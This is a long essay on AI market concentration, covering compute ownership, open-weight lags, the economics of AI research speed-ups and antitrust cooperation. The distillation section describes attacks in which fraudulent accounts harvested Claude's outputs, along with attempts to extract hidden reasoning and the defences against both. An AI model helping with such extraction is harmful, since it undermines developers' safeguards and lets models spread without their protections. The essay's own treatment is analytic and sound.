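Narechania and Sitaraman's best evidence comes from the layers below the models. They reported that Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. Only TSMC and Samsung could make such small, powerful chips, and they needed machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sold, for up to $200 million each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI computing power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

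A company that controls chips or cloud computing can favour its own models or require customers to buy several of its products together. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open-weight models would solve this, because people still need chips or cloud computing to run them.

Distribution can be another bottleneck. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, point to mobile operating systems, office software and online platforms, many of which belong to companies with a lot of market power. If those companies also sell AI, a rival with a better model may struggle to reach customers. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, though, a merger between a developer and a deployer has benefits, because it removes the fee between them and encourages investment in the product. The merger also commits the product to one model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.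 It is good for consumers when the deployer learns a lot from experience, but can be bad when the deployer learns little.

Azoulay and colleagues write that a firm can protect its lead by keeping rivals from using its knowledge, or by controlling something else they need, such as computing power or private data. They expected the knowledge to leak out eventually, but control of the other assets to keep the market concentrated. If they are right, forcing a leader to publish its methods would share knowledge that rivals would eventually get anyway, and leave the bigger barrier in place.

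Their best hope was that one technology giant would break with the others and support open models for its own commercial reasons. Meta seemed the most likely to do so. But in April 2026, Xu and colleagues note, Meta launched its Muse Spark model without letting people download the weights.

Recent history supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that owning infrastructure doesn't guarantee success with models. In 2017 Google had enormous computing resources and plenty of money, and its researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Both took money from large technology companies, but none of those companies owns either outright. A large firm can also increase competition by moving into another layer, as Google has done by designing chips that compete with Nvidia's.

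Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than models, and they leave those markets out of their main argument. They could therefore be right about models while Narechania and Sitaraman are right about chips and cloud computing. Customers would then have a real choice of model, but much of what they paid would go to the same few suppliers of computing power.

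### What a financial crash could do

A market could also become concentrated because most competitors run out of money. American railways are the usual precedent. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in railway construction between 1869 and 1896, with spending in the early 1870s peaking at nearly 5 per cent of GDP. A financial panic in 1873 set off a wave of consolidation, and by the early twentieth century just seven groups of financiers held two-thirds of American track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

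Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI crash could likewise let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies that own cloud infrastructure would have an advantage. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can afford short-term losses and that they earn money from every developer that needs more computing power. A developer that depends on new investment lacks that protection. In a crash, the firm with the most cash might outlast a rival with a better model or lower costs.

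Fortune reports that, until recently, many investors took comfort in big technology companies paying for much of the boom out of their profits. That may make a general collapse less likely, but it also suggests that these companies would be the ones buying failing firms if a collapse came. Regulators could find such purchases hard to stop, because American merger law can allow a competitor to buy a failing firm when no better buyer is available.

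A bankrupt railway might own the only line between two towns, and the line would stay useful for decades. But a bankrupt AI developer leaves behind model weights that soon go out of date and, if it owns any, chips that other companies could use. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could also outlast a crash and give others something to build on, if regulators support them. A crash could therefore remove several competitors at once without preventing new ones from starting later.

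### What market power would do

Athey and Scott Morton assume that a single foreign company supplies AI and work out the effects on the country that buys it. They don't try to predict whether AI will become a monopoly.

The economy in the main model has two sectors. In one, many firms sell slightly different products, and each firm decides whether to adopt AI. Firms that adopt it stop employing unskilled workers, who have to find jobs in the other sector, which pushes down wages there. The AI company charges each adopting firm an access fee, plus a usage fee for each unit the firm produces.

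Athey and Scott Morton express the effect on the country's welfare as a ratio:

Welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (m0 ÷ m1)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (Y1 ÷ Y0)

m0 and m1 are the costs of making one more unit without and with AI, and Y0 and Y1 are national income without and with it. F is the fixed cost that each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee. α is the share of spending that goes to the AI-using sector, and σ measures how readily customers swap one product for another.

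A higher usage fee raises m1, so AI saves firms less money. With a higher access fee, fewer firms can survive, so customers have less variety. Both fees send income abroad. If, for example, α is 0.5, σ is 3 and the access fee equals F, the middle term is about 0.84, so the loss of variety alone would reduce welfare by about 16 per cent. AI could still leave the country better off if it saved enough on production.

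The AI monopolist can't charge whatever it likes, because firms could go back to employing people. As more firms adopt AI, unskilled wages fall and going back becomes more attractive. Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges as much as it can without driving firms away. If the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

They also describe a "double harm" to displaced workers, who can lose out when cheap AI arrives and again when its price goes up. In this model a firm adopts AI completely or not at all, so a small price rise doesn't make employers use less AI and bring back jobs, but it does make goods more expensive. This doesn't happen under all conditions, and the national losses would be smaller in a country whose own AI companies kept and spent their profits there.

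Goldstein and Salib are less worried about market power. They cite the Nobel-winning economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when firms face real competition but can still profit from new ideas. About four companies compete at the frontier, and followers soon erode any extra profit those companies make. Goldstein and Salib think this may be close to the ideal. This argument is a reason to tolerate some market power, but it doesn't show that AI lacks the features of a natural monopoly, and it holds only as long as the followers keep up.

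Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which competition leaves AI companies with huge sales but thin profits. By 2045, four companies might each take in $10 trillion a year and keep only 1 per cent of it, or $100 billion, as profit. They say such companies would still be "immensely powerful", despite having no market power in the economic sense.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios for the future structure of the AI market, based on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. It leaves open which scenario will occur.

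| Scenario | Can customers easily swap one model for another? | Capital needed to compete | Who does well from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Makers and distributors of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure, with some room for application makers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general-purpose work | Low | Firms with private data and expertise in a particular field |
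| Big AI | No | High | Frontier developers and big technology companies |

Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of frontier developers. Companies that provide chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, which fits Narechania and Sitaraman's concern about the lower layers.

How customers respond to price changes would give some indication of whether the market is tending towards monopoly. If a developer raised its prices by 10 per cent and most of its customers left within weeks, that would suggest models are close to interchangeable. If customers stayed even though a rival offered something similar for less, they would either see a difference in quality or find it difficult or expensive to switch. Trials in which companies moved real work from one model to another could help show which explanation is right.

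One test of the capital barrier could be whether new companies reach the frontier without backing from a technology giant or a government. Another is how the cost of developing each new model, including research, compares with the revenue it brings in. Evidence for Specialized Frontiers would be a hospital group or an engineering firm whose own model beat the best general models in its field year after year, since the next general model might erase a brief lead.

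Profit margins would distinguish Brent Crude AI from Big AI better than market shares would, because a few large companies would make most of the sales in both. Under Brent Crude AI, developers would compete away most of their profits and the money would go to the owners of chips and data centres, whereas under Big AI the developers could keep a lot of it.

The very high cost of frontier models in 2026 points towards one of those two scenarios. Customers also pay Anthropic and OpenAI tens of billions of dollars a year, although they could download models that are only months behind. That suggests customers don't yet regard the models as interchangeable, unless they are mostly paying for convenience and reliable service. But if the two companies have to spend nearly all of that money on computing power, they are closer to Brent Crude AI than their sales suggest.

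## How AI capabilities spread without compulsion

Other developers have come within months of the frontier without any law forcing the leaders to help them. They read published research, hire the leaders' staff, train on the outputs of the leaders' models and work things out for themselves. Computing also keeps getting cheaper, and some developers release their model weights for free. Leaders can do a lot to limit some of these routes but almost nothing to limit others.

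### Research, staff and rediscovery

When a developer publishes a method, every competitor can read it the same day, but they still have to get it working. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods perfectly on the day of release might need three months for a training run, while the rival kept improving. A leader can withhold its own methods, but it can't stop its competitors from publishing theirs, and it benefits when they do. For example, DeepSeek's published techniques for saving computing power are as useful to a company with many chips as to one with few.

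An engineer who changes employer can bring know-how that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed. Leading companies can pay people to stay. Epoch AI puts pay for junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leading companies can also sue over stolen trade secrets, but California, where many of these people work, doesn't let employers enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. People also move to the leading companies, especially from universities, so staff turnover doesn't always help the companies that are behind.

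Sometimes a follower only needs to learn that something is possible. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, came out with limited public information about how it worked, but a small academic team got close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, several other developers had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess. A leader can only be sure of preventing this by keeping the breakthrough secret, which means not selling it.

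Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a large shortage of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Those two still spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't need to spend so much on experiments if copying the leaders' results were enough.

### How much distillation explains

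A trailing developer can start training on a stronger model's answers as soon as that model goes on sale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

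Anthropic said that the rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with the laboratories and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Nathan Lambert, a critic of the Fable 5 restriction, was more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or part of one), the other two companies' exchanges might come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, far more than the roughly 20 billion Lambert's team used to fine-tune an open model called Olmo 3.

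Even so, Lambert would not call distillation crucial to these companies. Training a model on another model's answers sometimes makes it worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, because a model has to learn from its own attempts. Producing those attempts uses most of the computing power, and a company that is catching up can't use Claude's attempts instead.

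Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a follower get close to frontier abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If distillation cut the computing power needed by a factor of four, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still be at a 2.5-to-1 disadvantage. Small models also have less capacity to reproduce a larger model's abilities. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. A model with 32 billion weights distilled from it scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

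Leading AI developers have recently become much better at blocking distillation, mainly by guarding their models' raw reasoning. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes a test in which Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4 per cent on a programming test and the second 71.8 per cent, so hiding the reasoning helps, but a student model can still learn a lot from summaries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, writes that OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against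 GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic turned away paying traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, and O’Shei objects that customers need to see a model's reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Distillers can also move to whichever leading developer has the weakest protection. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues instead reword the reasoning so that it stays correct but is less useful for training.

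If followers depend heavily on distillation, they should start to fall further behind now that the leaders have introduced new defences against it. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Moonshot released a strong model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, but it may have gathered much of its training data before the defences took effect.

### Cheaper computing

An existing capability gets easier to reach as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year, so work that cost $1,300 would cost $100 a year later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, with better algorithms contributing about 3-fold. Estimates from other studies it cites range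 from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

These figures are for running a model. The cost of training one to a given level falls more slowly. Goldstein and Salib use an estimate that it halves every eight months, which is about a 2.8-fold fall each year. Falling costs therefore help people who want to use last year's capabilities more than companies that want to build them from scratch. Epoch AI also found that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

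A leading developer can't stop old capabilities from getting cheaper, but it can keep spending money to develop new ones. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year. Governments can also restrict chip exports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

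### Why developers give their weights away

Open weights pass on a finished model at once, and a leader can't close this route if another company is giving them away.

Some companies release open models because they make their money from something else. Nvidia sells chips, and Amazon sells cloud computing and designs its own chips, so both gain if good models are cheap and plentiful. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, 2026, a few months after closing its AGI laboratory. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) recalls Amazon's chief executive saying that customers want a good open model they can control and worry about depending on China in the long term. Ergo's licence includes revenue sharing. Such licences are becoming more common, but Lambert doesn't know whether they bring in enough money to last.

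Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that outside developers would help improve open models and that public scrutiny would make them safer. Other companies release open models after a competitor does. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. A developer that is short of chips also has reason to release its model openly, because users can run it on their own chips.

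### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of open-weight models on a general index of ability with the dates when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, with 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

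Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI has a general index and a separate one for cybersecurity, which Barry used to place Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own cybersecurity tests for its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, combined 17 benchmarks on various subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

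| Measured by | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, general index, December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Raschka | Best American open-weight model, same index and date | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index, average as of October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
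| Epoch AI | Chinese against American models, general index, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Barry | Best open-weight model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cybersecurity, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
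| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag depends partly on the subject, so a follower can be close in mathematics and well behind in hacking. Within cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of about four months on narrow tasks and seven on long ones.

The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because another 29 days had passed. A snapshot taken just after a big release will make followers look closer than they usually are. Averaging over several months evens this out.

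Followers also look better on tests they can prepare for. The four-month difference between public and private benchmarks is the clearest sign of this, although the two sets may differ in other ways. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can raise its score on a public benchmark by training its model on tasks that closely resemble it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. Private tests are probably the better guide for a buyer or a government.

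All of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. A follower that is three months behind but improves half as fast as the leader did will need six months.

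### What a lag of three months means

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) found in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The ratio between a leader and a follower is then:

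Leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

With a three-month lag, the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(3 ÷ 3.6), or about 1.8, times as long as the follower's can. With a lag of six and a half months, the ratio is about 3.5. If the leader's model can handle tasks that take a person 24 hours, a follower three months behind can handle tasks of 13 to 14 hours, and one six and a half months behind can handle tasks of just under seven hours.

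The same lag leaves open models further behind when closed models improve faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed models by 4.4 months. Using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, it calculated a closed-to-open ratio of 1.74. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio would be about 2.3.

This converts time into one measure of capability, but it doesn't measure power. A company whose model handles tasks 1.8 times as long is not 1.8 times as rich or influential, and its customers might not notice any difference on a job that takes a person half an hour. The conversion also doesn't show whether followers this close can stop a leader from dominating.

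### Whether the lags will stay short

Cloutier and colleagues are the most optimistic about followers catching up. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that in each new era, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first leading closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1 and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents.

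Three eras are a small sample, and the result depends on the choice of models. The improvement is much smaller if Opus 4.5 is replaced by its competitor, OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.2, which open models took six months to match. By then, the leading developers had also moved on to newer models. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months in 2025 to four in 2026, so followers seem to be keeping pace but not catching up.

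Public release dates also hide part of the lead. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that up to 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5. Followers also delay their releases, so the full lead isn't simply the gap between release dates plus the leader's delay. Suppose a leader releases a model four months after finishing it, and three months later a follower releases an equally good one that it has held for a month. The leader was six months ahead, but the release dates are only three months apart.

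So far, keeping a model from the public hasn't kept its abilities scarce for long. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that comparable models had arrived, with GLM-5.3 as their example. They work for Anthropic, which also says that Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, distilled cyber abilities from leading American models. If so, a leading developer that withheld all its strongest models might stay ahead for more than five months.

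Leading developers might pull away for other reasons. They can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, which Epoch AI thinks could widen the gap within a few years even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a clear technical advantage by training continuously on user feedback. That would weaken Goldstein and Salib's case against natural monopoly, since they thought user data hardly mattered. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

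The supply of open weights is less secure than the ability to build good models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight models released between January 2025 and August 2026, nine of them Chinese. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba, like Meta, is moving towards closed models. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Each company could decide not to release the weights of its next model, especially if it could earn more by charging for access.

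Governments could also cut off the supply. In July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, American companies were already moving work to cheaper Chinese models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of models. This ranking overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market, because most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. But most corporate work doesn't need the best model, so American AI developers stood to lose a lot of routine business.

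Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology. The case for restrictions is partly about safety, since Anthropic had warned in February that models built by illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against misuse. A ban would also have protected American developers from cheap competition. Mozilla's main argument against restrictions is about ownership. It cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little or no commercial market, and says the broadcaster could never have rented such models.

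Beijing could end the releases too. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* at first took a speech that July by China's leader, Xi Jinping, as strong support for keeping AI open, but said subtler readings were possible. If the policy changed, people would keep the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro they had already downloaded, but the model would fall further behind. After about three months it would be as far behind as Ergo was in December, and from then on the supply would depend largely on whether Amazon and a few other American companies still wanted to give their models away.

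## Whether many developers would keep one another in check

As long as followers stay only months behind, many people see no reason for governments to intervene. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, as saying in March that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that they seemed to overtake one another every week. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that different companies lead in different parts of the market. OpenAI is ahead with consumers and Anthropic seems to be ahead with businesses, while Google and Microsoft benefit from their existing products and infrastructure.

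The case for leaving the market alone depends on three claims:

1. Several developers will have models of similar ability.
2. They will stay independent of one another.
3. Customers and governments will be able to switch between them.

If all three claims hold, a developer that overcharges people or tries to coerce them will lose them to its rivals, so no developer can dominate. The first claim describes 2026 fairly well, but it could stop being true within months if AI takes over AI research.

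### If AI speeds up AI research

Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. Better models help them find better training methods, which produce better models. As long as people do a large part of the work, they limit how fast this cycle can go. If AI systems could do nearly all of it, progress might suddenly speed up for the first developer to have such systems.

Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader and both are improving at the same pace. The leader's model then passes a threshold where it can do most of the research, and the leader's pace triples. The follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same threshold. The table measures progress from the threshold, in months at the old pace.

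| Months since the leader passed the threshold | Leader's position | Follower's position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |

After three months, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of nine months of progress at the old pace. The follower still reaches each level three months after the leader, so the lag measured by dates hasn't changed. But if METR's measure of task length tracked overall progress, the leader's model could now handle tasks about 5.7 times as long as the follower's, up from 1.8 times.

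The gap stops growing once both developers are improving at the faster pace. But if the leader's pace tripled again in the third month and the follower's only in the sixth, the gap would reach 27 months.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project how likely such a loop is. They were discussing a version in which AI systems make better and better use of a fixed stock of chips and become more competent than any human expert before 2029.

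| | Chance of such a loop before 2029 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil | 10 to 20 per cent, or around 20 per cent in Patel's summary | There isn't enough evidence that the loop would run for long before fizzling out |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50 per cent | Full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and progress would then probably accelerate a lot |

These are the guesses of two well-informed people, and Patel found that they agreed on more than he had expected. The loop they had in mind is also much more extreme than the one in the table. Erdil gave the example of ten years of progress in six months, a 20-fold speed-up, which would turn a three-month lag into a five-year lead. A tripling should be more likely. Even if Erdil's numbers are right, it would be unwise to assume that today's gaps will stay small.

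Copying would shrink the gap. If the follower learned enough from the leader to double its pace before the threshold, it would reach the threshold in a month and a half instead of three months. The leader would then be ahead by only four and a half months of progress at the old pace.

But the follower can copy only models it has access to. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that leading developers will devote more and more of their computing power to their own research, because a very good model is more valuable to them for doing research than for selling. He can imagine Anthropic keeping its best model to itself for six months. Distillers couldn't query it, and rivals might not know it existed.

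A follower with fewer chips might also get a smaller speed-up when it reached the threshold. According to Dylan Patel, most of the leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts of computing power each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. He doesn't think this matters much yet. Anthropic's main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts at a time, and leading developers use most of their computing power for experiments. But if AI systems were thinking up the experiments, the developer with the most chips could test many more of their ideas.

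### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI project could get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky thought a project with only a small lead could move out of its rivals' reach if it was the first to build an AI good enough at improving its own design. Such an AI would use each improvement to find the next, and might go from unremarkable to vastly superhuman in weeks or less. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each split atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, and explodes if it sets off slightly more.

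Hanson expected growth to be spread over many projects because he thought most progress came from many small improvements, which people trade, copy and build on. He pointed out that farming and industry had each made the economy grow far faster, but no single farm or factory had taken over the world. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would make his team better at building tools. The team produced the computer mouse and much else, but the rest of the industry adopted its ideas and outgrew it.

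Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AI systems could use one another's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought differences in design would make this hard. Hanson expected projects that shared knowledge to beat those that didn't.

The evidence so far favors Hanson on that point, since distillation works between different companies' models. Frontier AI has also come from big companies with huge numbers of chips and close competitors, rather than from a small team with a brilliant idea. Yudkowsky better predicted what AI would be like. A few general methods have turned out to work for almost everything, whereas Hanson had stressed how much detailed knowledge people would need to put in.

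None of this settles the main question, because no AI system yet runs a frontier research programme alone. Hanson's historical examples are also weaker evidence about AI than they look, since a farm or a factory couldn't copy its best workers. Hanson expected that people would one day run copies of human minds on computers, and still thought many competing owners would share the gains. Whether they would depends a lot on who has the computers.

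### Shared suppliers and investors

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on companies in that group. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of chips designed by Google, whose Gemini models compete with its own.

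Developers now rent from other rivals too. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, has leased computing power to Anthropic and Google. Dylan Patel put the price at $25 million to $40 million per megawatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared with the usual $10 million to $15 million. He says SpaceX and Meta can charge so much because they build data centres before they have a customer, and decide afterwards whether to use the chips themselves or rent them out.

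At those prices, a supplier has a strong reason to keep leasing chips to its competitors. It would lose that reason if its own models improved enough to earn more from the same chips. It could then let the leases run out, and a developer that had looked like an independent rival would have to find thousands of megawatts of computing capacity elsewhere.

The computing power developers use can differ from what they own. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic took about 30 per cent of the capacity added in 2026, and that contracts already signed would give them 40 to 50 per cent of the capacity added in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so these shares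 represent more computing power than the electricity figures suggest. If the trend continued, the two companies would control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

They can afford this because they earn more from each chip. Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, several times the usual rent, so it can outbid nearly anyone. A bigger share of the chips should then help it build a better model and earn still more.

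Dylan Patel acknowledges that there are limits. To keep tripling their capacity each year, the two companies would need to buy 70 to 80 per cent of all the capacity built in 2028. That would push up the price, and Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much. If governments stopped the two from releasing their best models, they would also lose some of their advantage over cheaper competitors. The forecast for 2028 is much less certain than Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, but it doesn't have to be exactly right to matter, because two companies with half the world's chips could compete fiercely with each other and still be almost impossible for a newcomer to challenge.

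Investment also ties rivals together. In the Financial Times' *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, a former litigation official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argues that big cloud companies are taking controlling stakes in AI companies and steering the industry to suit their own infrastructure. Even a stake well short of control makes competition a little less attractive. If a cloud company owns 15 per cent of a rival developer and takes $100 million of profit from that rival by cutting prices, it loses $15 million on its investment. That would rarely stop a price cut, but an investor that also supplies the rival's chips can influence the rival in more serious ways.

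### Agreements between rivals

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that leading developers could test one another's models, report accidents to each other and agree to pause if a model passed a danger threshold. Lawfare, a legal publication, cites Anthropic's view that pausing alone would only change which developer was ahead.

The trouble is that competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law. American courts treat some agreements to limit output as illegal in themselves, whatever the motive. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Jim Banks, would create an exemption for two kinds of cooperation:

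- Companies could exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, such as foreign theft or distillation, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control.
- They could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI in order to reduce those risks, if they told the Justice Department in writing first.

Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) announced the bill on July 23 as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor". Companies that relied on it would have to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had any other purpose. The government could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

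Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. Its writers advised the sponsors on it through the Law Reform Institute, and they say company lawyers are too nervous to let researchers call their counterparts at other developers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, has discussed only cautiously how to identify distillation and has not discussed how to counter it.

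An agreement could also achieve things that no company can alone. Suppose three developers have equally good models and two of them at first offer access only to trusted customers. Chinese developers can still distill the third company's model, so the first two lose sales without keeping an equally good model out of reach. All three would have to agree to restrict access, and antitrust law discourages such agreements. Just Security adds that companies might want to give the government longer than the current voluntary 30 days to examine new models, but not if competitors could use the time to overtake them.

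The new bill has a precedent. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that competitors could share information about cyberattacks, and in 2015 Congress put a similar protection into law. That law let companies share information and help one another. The new bill goes further by letting them agree on when to release their products, or even whether to train them.

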